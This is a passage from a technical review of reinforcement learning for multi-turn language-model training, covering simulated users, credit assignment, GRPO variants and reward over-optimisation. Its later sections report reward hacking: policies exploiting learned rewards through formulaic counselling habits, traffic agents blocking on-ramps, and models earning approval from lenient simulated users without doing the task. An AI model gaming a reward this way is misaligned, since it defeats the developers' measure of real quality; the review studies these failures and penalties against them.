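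Gao and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves, so they may have tuned them unevenly, although the strongest baseline was their own earlier method. Five turns is also a short horizon. In the main experiment, the same model played the user in training and testing, so the test could not show whether REFUEL had adapted to that particular user.

### Judgements of whole conversations

Developers can also change what the judge sees. In the experiment with simulated teachers and students described earlier, *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg et al., 2024) included a second baseline that accounted for later turns. It labeled individual replies by continuing each of two candidates to the end of the conversation and comparing the complete conversations. The teacher trained on these labels did no better than the one trained on direct ratings of single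 turns; the latter won 51.5% of comparisons between them. A teacher trained with a conversation-level reward model beat both about 60% of the time.

Shani and colleagues suggest that preference labels go out of date. Each label is based on how the conversation went when an earlier version of the teacher being trained continued it, but training changes the teacher and therefore what would happen next. Even a reward that accounts for later turns can thus suffer from distribution shift.

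The paper's own method, MTPO, scores each conversation by how likely it is to be preferred to one from the current policy. Its better variant won 71% of comparisons with conversation-level RLHF when the models had 770 million parameters, and 86% when they had 3 billion. Against models trained on single-turn ratings, it won 72% and 95% at the same two sizes. In a separate car-selling simulation, where the true reward was the sale price, MTPO learned from comparisons of conversations and reached an average price of 58.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the price itself reached 58.4, so the comparisons contained enough information to learn the task.

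The single-turn and multi-turn methods used different labels and different training procedures. The win rates therefore support judging whole conversations, but they do not show how much of the difference came from the roll-in.

### When stored conversations are enough

Collecting new roll-ins takes a lot of computation because each round of training needs complete new conversations. *DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in a task where a model gets up to five attempts at a problem. After each wrong answer, the model receives the same short message telling it to think again. DRIFT collects conversations once, from the starting model, and gives each a weight proportional to e^(R/β). R, the reward, is highest for a correct first answer and shrinks with each further attempt. The model then learns to imitate only the final answers, in proportion to the weights of their conversations.

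With β = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, a conversation with a reward of 1 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with a reward of 0.9. These weights come from the same formula as DPO, applied to whole conversations instead of single replies. Because the feedback is fixed, a high reward can only come from the model's answers. With an unpredictable user, conversations that went well by luck would also get more weight.

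Mu and colleagues measured how often models solved a problem within five attempts, averaged over six sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| Imitation of stored five-turn conversations | 54.9% | 50.0% |
| Best online reinforcement learning | 60.2% | 56.1% |
| DRIFT | 60.5% | 55.6% |

DRIFT matched online training while using far fewer resources. This is consistent with the REFUEL results because DRIFT's stored conversations came from the model itself and the user's reply was always the same. Training on every answer instead of only the last one made DRIFT worse, since all the earlier answers in a successful conversation were wrong. DRIFT's main limitation is that it can make a useful strategy more common only if the starting model already uses it sometimes. Collecting new conversations partway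 through training brought a modest further gain.

### Real histories or simulated users

Stored conversations usually pair a real user's messages with another policy's replies, which creates a distribution shift when a new model is trained on them. Simulating the conversations removes this shift because the model writes its own replies, but it introduces another because an artificial user replaces the real one. Wang and colleagues prove that errors in the simulated user's behaviour can affect the expected return as much as equally large changes in the policy, with the same quadratic bound.

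Their experiments show how much the simulated user can matter. They trained Gemma-3-4B three times in each condition. In mathematics tutoring, accuracy was 85.0% after training on stored histories and 89.3% after training with a simulated user. In document editing, switching to the simulated user lowered the score for similarity to the target text from 33.8 to 26.1, below the untrained model's 32.2. Wang and colleagues argue that such simulated users accept poor work too readily, so a model can earn approval without doing the task.

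Fine-tuning the simulated user on example conversations then raised the results to 91.5% and 34.6. The editing score is still only 0.8 points better than with stored histories, which is less than the variation between runs. The simulated user was meant to imitate people, but a larger language model had written the user's side of those example conversations.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained Qwen2.5-3B either on single replies to real chat histories or on conversations of up to five turns with various simulated users. They kept the judges, scoring rules and learning algorithm the same, then tested the resulting assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real chats.

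On WildBench, the assistant trained on single replies won 57% to 63% of comparisons against each of the three assistants trained with a language model told to act as a user. It tied, at 49.3%, with the assistant whose simulated user had learned from real people's messages. WildBench favours single-reply training because it tests one reply to a stored history. Suh and colleagues also tested whole conversations with five simulated users. The assistant trained with the more realistic user outscored the single-reply assistant in all five tests, by 0.9 to 2.2 points, with both scoring above 80.

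A study with 283 people confirmed that the choice of simulated user matters. The assistant trained with a role-playing model as its user won 51% of comparisons with the original assistant, while the one trained with a more realistic simulated user won 58%. These results weaken the case for REFUEL's simulated conversations, since its user was also a language model guided only by a prompt. Neither group repeated REFUEL's full comparison, and both used small models. Nobody appears to have run that comparison on the much stronger models of late 2026.

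Developers of deployed chatbots could avoid both kinds of shift by learning from their current model's conversations with real users. *Iterative Policy Optimization* proposes collecting a batch of these conversations, fitting a Q-function to their outcomes, and using that function as the reward in ordinary single-turn GRPO. Developers then deploy the improved model and repeat the cycle. The paper proves that if the new policy's replies have an average Q-value at least as high as the old policy's in every context, its expected return is also at least as high.

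A bandit method can therefore improve a multi-turn policy if its reward includes expected future reward. The proof requires exact Q-values, and estimated Q-values are reliable only for the kinds of reply that appear in the batch. The method beat single-turn and multi-turn baselines on six negotiation tasks, but a language model simulated the other party in those tasks too.

When each episode is a single reply, improving the replies in a representative set of logged contexts is enough to improve the deployed policy. In conversations, this finding *held under a stated condition*: the training contexts must cover those a better policy would reach, and each reply's score must include its effect on later turns. The usual practice of training only the last reply to a stored history doesn't guarantee that either requirement is met.

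## Credit assignment from one judgement of the outcome

When a negotiation collapses after twelve turns, a training method has to work out from that one bad result which of the agent's replies caused it. One way to solve this credit assignment problem is to fit a Q-function to past outcomes, as *Iterative Policy Optimization* does. The problem doesn't arise in a bandit setting (H = 1), because there is only one action and the outcome label is also the step label.

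### The price of a single label

Suppose a task has 50 environment steps, and the reward at each step includes independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A developer wants to know whether one action at step 20 yields 0.5 more reward than another. If each step is labelled separately, the developer needs 72 trajectories per action for that difference to be three times its standard error. An outcome label includes the noise from all 50 steps, so its variance is 50 times as large and the same comparison needs 3,600 trajectories per action.

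If the agent varies its actions independently at every step, a regression on the same 7,200 outcome labels can estimate the effects of all 50 steps at once. Step labels also lose much of their advantage when an action affects later steps. To measure the full effect of the action at step 20, the developer must add up the labels from step 20 to step 50, and that sum includes the noise of all 31 steps.

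### Why outcome labels can be enough

A 50-fold increase in data is large, but many researchers expected outcome labels to require an exponential increase. Suppose the stored data come from a policy that tosses a coin between two actions at each of 50 steps, and the developer wants to evaluate a policy that always takes the first action. If there is only one possible situation at each step, the new policy takes each action at most twice as often as the old one, but it produces its single trajectory 2^50 (about 10^15) times as often. The factor of 2 is the relevant one for step labels, which describe individual actions, but the larger factor seemed unavoidable for outcome labels because they describe whole trajectories.

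Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the smaller factor is enough. Their method splits the stored trajectories into two halves. On the first half, it looks for step rewards whose sum along each trajectory best matches the outcome label. It then uses these to fill in the missing step rewards in the second half, and runs any algorithm that needs step labels. The proof assumes that the total reward of a trajectory lies between 0 and 1 and that the set of candidate reward functions, R, includes the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in a policy's estimated return is then at most of the order of

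H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

where n is the number of trajectories and C is the largest factor by which the policy visits any pair of situation and action more often than the stored data do. Reducing the error to ε therefore takes on the order of H³C/ε² trajectories, ignoring logarithms. That is polynomial in the horizon instead of exponential.

The difficulty in the proof is that errors can cancel. The fitted rewards might be too high by 0.5 in the first half of a stored trajectory and too low by 0.5 in the second half, leaving the total correct. A new policy could then expose the errors by joining that first half to a different second half. Jia and colleagues rule this out with a change-of-measure lemma, which relies on the Markov property. What happens after a situation does not depend on how the agent reached it, so later errors cannot adjust to offset earlier ones. If stored trajectories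 often pass through a situation and the earlier error differs between routes into it, some totals will be wrong and the fit will be poor. A good fit therefore requires the earlier error to be almost the same on every route into the situation, and the later error to be almost its opposite on every route out.

The errors still cancel when a new policy recombines these routes. The argument fails only in situations that the stored data rarely reach, and the new policy reaches those at most C times as often as the data do. The lemma therefore limits the average squared error under the new policy to about H³C times the error on the stored data.

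Individual step rewards may still be wrong. At the fork described earlier, outcome labels cannot show whether the 10 comes from going left or from the room beyond. Crediting either one gives every policy the right return as long as the layout stays the same.

The theorem helps less with chatbots. Jia and colleagues note that when each state contains all the text so far, the last state identifies the whole trajectory, so C is as large as the trajectory factor. Guarantees for step labels also contain C, so outcome labels are still no worse in this respect. But both may need an impractical amount of data. The exponential saving applies to tasks such as robotics, where different histories can lead to the same state.

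Jia and colleagues extend the result to comparisons between whole trajectories under the Bradley-Terry model. Their proof joins the two trajectories end to end and reverses the sign of the rewards in the second, so the difference between their total rewards becomes the total reward of one longer trajectory. DPO has the same dependence on H and C when transitions are deterministic. But the error bound for comparisons contains the factor V × e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward. Raising V from 1 to 5 multiplies the bound by about 15,000, because comparisons between very unequal trajectories nearly always go the same way and give little information about the size of the gap. If every step could earn up to 1, V would equal H and the bound would be exponential in the horizon.

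### Advantages and Q-values as step rewards

Developers can also derive step labels from outcomes. They run a policy to the end several times from the same step and label the action taken there with the average result, which estimates its Q-value. Subtracting the state's value gives the advantage. The choice between the two matters if training then adds the labels up as rewards.

In a two-step example from Jia and colleagues, an agent first chooses between room B and room C, which earns no reward. It then takes one of two actions, which earn 1 or 0 in room B and 2/3 or 1/2 in room C. The policy that supplies the estimates goes to room B and takes the worse action in either room. The table shows what an agent would earn under each kind of label if it took the better action in the room it chose.

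| Choice | True return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room B | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Room C | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent that maximises the sum of Q-values goes to room C and loses a third of the available reward. Q-values include future rewards, so adding them up counts the same reward more than once. Advantages add up, on average, to the new policy's return minus the old policy's return. The old policy's return is constant, so maximising this sum also maximises the true return. Knox and colleagues' result about optimal advantages, described earlier, is a special case, because the same holds for the advantages of any policy. Errors in the estimates can still reduce the return, and the bound on this loss grows in proportion to H.

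### When outcome labels fail

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study how much more data is needed with outcome labels than with step labels when each step can earn up to 1. Their algorithm needs on the order of H⁴C/ε² trajectories for a task of H steps, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on the exponent of H. An earlier lower bound for step labels is H³/ε², so they conclude that outcome labels add one factor of H to the number of trajectories needed.

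Their hard case is a chain with one situation per step, two actions and deterministic transitions, and the stored data cover the best policy well (C is at most 2). The agent has nothing to explore and no transitions to learn, so the difficulty comes from the labels. A rough calculation explains the exponent. An outcome label between 0 and H can have a standard deviation of up to H/2, so n trajectories determine the effect of each action to within about H/√n. Mistakes of that size at all H steps add up to about H²/√n, and reducing this to ε takes about H⁴/ε² trajectories.

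The exponents in the two papers are not directly comparable, because Jia and colleagues cap the total reward at 1. Without that cap, their bound grows with H⁵, so Ren and Xie improve on it by a factor of H.

Outcome labels can be far worse if they record something other than a sum. Suppose each of H steps has one right action and one wrong one, and the label shows only whether every step was right. A random policy succeeds on average once in 2^H attempts, and every failure gets the same label. Ren and Xie prove that, with such labels, an algorithm needs at least 2^(H−2) trajectories to guarantee an expected loss below 1/8, which is about 262,000 for 20 steps and 3 × 10^14 for 50. With step labels, one trajectory would reveal the right action at every step.

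This is consistent with Jia and colleagues' theorem. Including the entire history in the state would turn the label into an ordinary reward at the last step. But only one in 2^H stored trajectories would then contain a perfect history, so C would be exponential in H. Coding agents that earn a reward only when a whole program works face a similar problem, unless they can repair mistakes or already succeed fairly often.

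In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study agents that collect their own data. Coverability replaces C in this setting, and measures how well the best possible dataset could cover everything the candidate policies might do. If coverability is C_cov and the candidate functions have about d parameters, their algorithm needs on the order of C_cov × d × H³/ε² trajectories. They also show that if an agent fits a reward model first and then explores with it, errors in the model can keep the agent away from the data that would correct them, in the worst case forever. Their algorithm instead chooses the reward model and the value function together.

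Chen and colleagues also construct a task where outcome labels are exponentially worse than step labels, even with a horizon of two environment steps. The agent knows the transition rule, and the reward applies a known curve to a weighted sum of d features. The agent can learn a good policy from step labels in about d²/ε² episodes, but with outcome labels it needs exponentially many in d. Step labels let an algorithm exploit the simple form of the reward even without good coverability. An outcome label gives only the sum of two such rewards, which no longer has that form.

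| Source of data | What the label measures | Trajectories needed, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Stored, with coverage C | Sum of step rewards, at most 1 in total | At most H³C/ε² |
| Stored, with coverage C | Sum of step rewards, each at most 1 | H⁴C/ε² |
| Stored, with C at most 2 | Whether every step succeeded | At least 2^H |
| Collected by the agent, with coverability C_cov | Sum of step rewards, at most 1 in total | At most C_cov × d × H³/ε² |
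| Collected by the agent, with no limit on C_cov | Sum of two rewards of a special form | Exponential in d |

The results agree once these assumptions are clear. In a bandit setting, one label per episode loses no information. In sequential tasks, the finding that such labels are enough to learn a good policy efficiently *held under a stated condition*: the label must measure a sum of step rewards, and either the data must cover the situations and actions that matter or the agent must be able to reach them. Even then, a long task can need many more trajectories.

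### Group-relative training over many turns

GRPO, the group-based method introduced in the first section, gives every token in a run the same credit, which is the run's score minus the group average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. In effect, the method treats the whole trajectory as one action.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split this credit into three parts. For any turn, if R is the score of the run and M is the average score,

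R − M = (R − Q) + A + (V − M)

where Q is the Q-value of the reply, A is its advantage and V is the value of the situation before it. R − Q is luck after the reply, and V − M reflects how good the situation already was. Only A belongs to the reply itself. The table applies the formula to the tutor that tosses a coin on turn one and then takes the better action, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

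| Session | Turn | GRPO credit | Later luck | True advantage | Earlier situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, student becomes ready, ask | 1 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Ask, student becomes ready, ask | 2 | +0.7 | 0 | 0 | +0.7 |
| Ask, student stays stuck, tell | 1 | −1.3 | −1.6 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Ask, student stays stuck, tell | 2 | −1.3 | 0 | 0 | −1.3 |

In the unlucky session, GRPO makes the opening question less likely even though it was the better move. Over many sessions, the luck averages out and the question receives its correct credit of +0.3. The error from the earlier situation remains in the credit, but it is the same for every action available in that situation, so it would cancel on average in a plain policy-gradient update and only add noise. *SeeUPO* showed that GRPO's clipped updates don't guarantee this cancellation. The finding that a score minus its group average estimates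 an action's advantage *broke* at a horizon of two turns.

The damage varies in practice. In *Turn-PPO*, Li and colleagues compared GRPO with two versions of PPO on WebShop, the simulated shopping site, and on Sokoban. PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to predict future reward. In the simplest form, an action's credit is the change in that prediction. The critic predicts after every token in the token version and once per turn in the turn version.

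| Task and model | PPO, one prediction per turn | PPO, one prediction per token | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without long reasoning | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with long reasoning | 0.55 | 0.54 | Collapsed |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | 2.29 | 1.93 | Collapsed |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | 3.74 | 2.90 | Collapsed |

GRPO did about as well as token PPO where it did not collapse. On WebShop with long reasoning, neither removing the division by the standard deviation nor removing the KL penalty prevented the collapse, and using more varied questions only delayed it. These failures are consistent with uniform credit causing the collapse, but they do not prove it.

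Comparing the two versions of PPO is a closer test of turn-level credit. The turn version scored 19% and 29% higher on Sokoban, but only 0.01 to 0.03 higher on WebShop. The turn version also changed the clipping by skipping the update for a whole reply when the policy has shifted too far, so credit may not explain the whole gain.

Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on text-adventure games with PPO and with RLOO, which has no critic and compares whole runs with one another. On quests that took at least four steps, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 98% of the time with PPO and 97% with RLOO. On eight-step quests, it succeeded 72% of the time with PPO and 47% with RLOO. The gap grew as credit assignment became harder, but this is a rough test of horizon because the longer quests also had twice as many rooms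 and objects.

In another set of games, Wang and Ammanabrolu varied how often the game rewarded progress and found that more frequent rewards did not always help. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 29% of the time.

| Average steps between rewards | Success with PPO | Success with RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 (reward only on completion) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.89 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.17 | 58% | 55% |

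PPO brought no improvement when rewards came about every three steps. Wang and Ammanabrolu suggest that poorly designed intermediate rewards can mislead an agent. They also found that GRPO, with one reward per run, raised an agent's test pass rate on software-engineering tasks from 4% to 22%, so training can succeed even when every step gets equal credit.

RTPO compares only replies made from the same point in a run, so earlier events don't affect their credit. It starts with the last turn of a recorded run and works backwards. At each turn, it restores the environment, samples several new replies and plays each one to the end with the current policy. A reply's credit is its final score minus the average final score of the replies from that point. REFUEL makes a similar comparison between two replies. The approach requires an environment that can be restored to an earlier point, which is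 not possible with a live user.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this method to use a calculator and web search. Across eight sets of mathematics and knowledge questions, the model averaged 61.7%, compared with 53.7% when trained with GRPO and 57.7% with SeeUPO. The advantage over GRPO is 8 percentage points. The 21.50% advantage reported in the abstract is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over the untrained model.

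Credit assignment probably explains only a small part of that difference. In the main experiment, the models acted on shortened histories, while GRPO and SeeUPO computed their updates from full ones. RTPO used the same context for acting and updating. When Li and colleagues gave every method they tested the full history throughout, SeeUPO's average on four mathematics sets rose from 48.8% to 76.3% and RTPO's from 53.4% to 79.1%. Two other methods that use branching runs scored 74.7% and 78.2%. Changing the context affected scores far more than changing the credit-assignment method did. This test left out GRPO, so it does not show how much turn-level credit improves on trajectory-level credit.

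RTPO also seemed to work better when it evaluated replies using continuations from the current policy. With continuations from an older version, its success rate fell from 29.1% to 23.3% on GAIA, a set of research tasks, and by 3.5 and 7 points on two other search benchmarks, but barely changed on a fourth. This supports Shani and colleagues' suggestion that labels based on future turns go out of date as the policy changes.

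### Turning many turns into one

*Iterative Policy Optimization* keeps single-turn GRPO but uses a newly fitted Q-function as the reward in each round. All the replies in a GRPO group continue the conversation from the same point, so subtracting the group average from each reply's reward estimates its advantage, as in a bandit setting.

This method is consistent with Jia and colleagues' counterexample because it never adds up Q-values over a trajectory. In the example with two rooms, the agent learns in the first round to choose room C and to take the better action in either room, which raises its return from 0 to 2/3. In the second round, the Q-values are estimated for this improved policy. Room B is now worth 1 and room C is worth 2/3, so the agent switches to room B and reaches the best possible return. A single round may not find the best policy, but with exact Q-values no round makes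 the policy worse.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B on six negotiation tasks, with four rounds of 400 conversations each. The single-turn baseline also used GRPO, but trained each turn as an independent problem. The table gives the average return on new negotiations, discounted by 10% per turn.

| Task | Untrained | Single-turn GRPO | GRPO with a learned Q-function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
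| Splitting money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing objects | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Sharing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Agreeing a job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Forming an alliance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The Q-function brought the clearest gains in dividing objects and forming an alliance, and made little difference when price was the only issue. In the object and job negotiations, the trained agents more often gave way on issues that mattered less to them in return for gains elsewhere, a strategy whose benefit appears only when the deal closes. On camping supplies, training the agent on whether each conversation ended in agreement, instead of using the Q-function, worked best and scored 0.54.

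The reduction moves the credit-assignment problem into the Q-function. Each training label for the Q-function is the outcome of one conversation, so it also depends on chance in every later turn. *Iterative Policy Optimization* acknowledges that very long or unpredictable tasks could make these estimates unreliable. The starting policy must also reach agreement often enough for the outcomes to differ, since a Q-function fitted only to failures gives GRPO no signal for improvement.

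## Over-optimising a learned reward and the penalties against it

A learned Q-function, like any reward model, is an estimate, and a policy trained against it drifts towards replies that the Q-function scores too highly. If training goes on long enough, the proxy reward can keep rising while the true reward falls. Researchers first measured this over-optimisation on single replies. The usual defence, a penalty for moving away from the original model, also comes from that setting.

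### The rise and fall on single replies

Measuring over-optimisation takes far more judgements than people can easily supply. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, and optimised a language model against each smaller model. The task was the same bandit problem as in InstructGPT's training.

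They compared two ways of optimising. Best-of-n sampling draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In both cases they measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the original model, in units called nats. For best-of-n this is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing among 1,000 replies moves the policy 5.9 nats. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward closely followed these curves:

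best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast the true reward rises at first, and β reflects how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Each method has its own values. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, the true reward peaks at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, and returns to its starting level at 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

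Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline was gentler. A larger policy gained less from training but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a given KL divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model might favour length well beyond the point where it helps. Simple random error in the scores would not explain the fall. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would still raise the true reward, though by less than it raised the proxy score.

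How far a policy can usefully move also depends on how many comparisons the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible replies are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats, no policy can gain more than

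σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 lifts the ceiling set by the data from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. That is a 37% increase for 500 times as much data. Doubling the data justifies moving the policy only about 0.7 nats further.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true reward and much smaller models as proxies. The highest true reward that each proxy could produce grew roughly with the square root of log M, although log M itself fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The experiments used only the first prompt of each conversation, and they selected or reweighted existing replies instead of training a policy.

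### The same pattern in conversations

Few studies have used the same model, reward and test to look for over-optimisation in both single replies and conversations. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) did so for clinical counselling in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. Their policy was a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, and their reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences between replies.

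In the single-turn run, the policy wrote one reply to each stored conversation, and training lasted 200 steps. To estimate true quality, Baldo and colleagues used MindEval, a benchmark in which the policy counsels simulated patients for ten turns and another language model rates it from 1 to 6. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell, averaging 3.39 over the last 50 steps. Two other judges rated the same conversations and also found declines, of 0.26 and 0.50 points. A separate run on short stories showed the same pattern, with a drop from 58.9 to 56.0 on a 100-point benchmark.

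Much of the damage came from repetition. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. The opening is harmless once, but a client will notice when most replies start with it. On MindEval, the score for natural, unformulaic communication fell by 0.77, from 3.29 to 2.52, while the other four scores fell by 0.12 to 0.25.

In the multi-turn run, MindEval performance again improved and then declined while the proxy reward kept rising, even though the reward model had the policy's earlier replies as input and could penalise a repeated opening. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the reward was the average of these scores. Baldo and colleagues report the MindEval scores only as a curve, so the size of the decline is hard to compare with that in the single-turn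 run.

Some of the exploits recurred too. In parallel runs, a separate language model periodically searched highly scored replies for bad habits and wrote a penalty for each one it found. It found 20 in single-turn training and 13 in multi-turn training. Both lists included asking several questions at once and offering the client a menu of options. The multi-turn list also included ending with a formulaic question and repeating at length what the client had said. These totals don't show which kind of training is easier to exploit, because the search used small samples and added at most one penalty at a time.

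These penalties worked better than extra training data for the reward model. With them, the single-turn policy averaged 3.84 on MindEval over the last 50 steps, and the multi-turn policy's score also stayed high. Baldo and colleagues then retrained the reward model on about 15,000 additional pairs that targeted the habits from the single-turn run, and trained a new policy against it. The new policy's MindEval score again rose and then fell, this time mostly because of different habits.

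In a bandit setting, optimising against a learned reward eventually lowers the true reward. This finding *held* in conversations of up to four turns. The two runs amount to a matched test, although a simulated patient supplied the later messages. It is *not tested* whether the formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted, or the link between data and distance in Aouad and colleagues' work, also describe training over many turns.

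### A penalty that misses where the policy goes

The standard remedy is the KL penalty on action probabilities described earlier. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it did little more than early stopping would, even on single replies. The true reward depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of whether a penalty or early stopping had limited that movement. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

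In a bandit setting, a penalty on actions is also a penalty on the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy visits each pair of context and action. For context x and action a, that frequency is p(x) × π(a|x), where p(x) is how often the context arrives. The policy doesn't affect p(x), so p(x) cancels when one policy's frequencies are divided by another's, leaving only the ratio of their action probabilities.

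In a sequential task, changing one action can alter everything that follows. Suppose an agent begins each 1,000-step episode at a door that the original, or base, policy opens 1% of the time. A new policy always opens the door and then behaves exactly as the base policy would. The KL penalty is log(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, all from the first step, which averages to 0.0046 nats per step over the episode. Yet the agent now spends the other 999 steps beyond the door, where the base policy seldom went and the reward model probably had little training data.

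*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward function that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy visits. A proxy can therefore be very wrong in situations that the base policy rarely reaches. Under the paper's definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

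They prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. It uses the chi-squared divergence, χ², between the two occupancy measures. To calculate χ², divide the new policy's frequency of each situation and action by the base policy's, average that ratio over the new policy's steps, and subtract 1. If r is the correlation between the two rewards, and σ_true and σ_proxy are their standard deviations under the base policy, then

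true gain/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are differences in average reward per step between the new policy and the base policy. The bound requires the base policy to have some chance of doing anything the new policy does. The penalty must be stronger when the correlation is weaker.

To illustrate the bound, suppose the door leads to a room where every action earns −1 but the proxy scores it as 1. If the agent leaves the door shut, it chooses at each later step between an action that earns 1 and one that earns −1, and the proxy scores both correctly. The base policy chooses each with probability 1/2. The proxy is wrong on 1% of the base policy's steps, so its correlation with the true reward is 0.98. The table compares a policy that leaves the door shut and always takes the better action with one that always opens the door. It ignores any reward on the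 first step.

| Compared with the base policy | Always takes the better action | Always opens the door |
|---|---|---|
| Change in proxy reward per step | +0.99 | +0.99 |
| Change in true reward per step | +1.01 | −0.99 |
| KL divergence of actions, whole episode | 692 nats | 4.6 nats |
| χ² divergence of occupancy measures | 1.0 | 99 |
| Lower bound on the change in true reward | +0.81 | −1.00 |

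Both policies earn the same proxy reward, but the penalty on actions is 150 times larger for the good policy because it has to change its behaviour at every step, so no weight on that penalty can make training favour it. The occupancy penalty correctly ranks the good policy above the bad one. More generally, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee a lower bound of this kind in sequential tasks.

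Using chi-squared instead of KL also matters. Even when applied to occupancy, KL grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' visit frequencies, while chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. A policy that spends all its time where the base policy spent 1% has an occupancy KL of 4.6 and a chi-squared divergence of 99.

### Traffic, pandemics, insulin and chatbots

An occupancy measure is hard to calculate directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish one policy's situation-action pairs from the other's. They use its output to estimate the ratio of how often the two policies produce a given pair, and calculate the penalty from that ratio.

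They tested this on three simulators where the proxy omits something important or gives it the wrong weight. In the traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is based on total commuting time. A policy trained on speed alone used its cars to block motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them never moved. The proxy for pandemic policy omits the political damage some decisions cause, and the one for insulin treatment gives the cost of insulin more weight than the patient's health. In a fourth task, a chatbot learned from a small reward model while a larger one supplied the true reward.

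The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best weight for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
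| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up far worse than the base policy it started from. Penalties on actions prevented most of this damage, but in the pandemic and glucose tasks they brought essentially no improvement over the base policy. The glucose simulator shows why. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's action probabilities, even as the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

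The occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the possible improvement in the glucose task but only 11% in the pandemic task. In the traffic task, the ordinary KL penalty achieved 70%, so it doesn't necessarily fail in long tasks. The chatbot task is a bandit problem, where the two kinds of penalty are the same. This task has no figure for training on the true reward because Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could exploit even the larger reward model used as the true reward.

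These figures overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because choosing the best weight required knowing the true reward. The theorem gives a formula for the weight, but the formula depends on the correlation r, which developers can only estimate if they cannot measure the true reward. However, the occupancy penalties tended to work over a wider range of weights.

### When no weight is right

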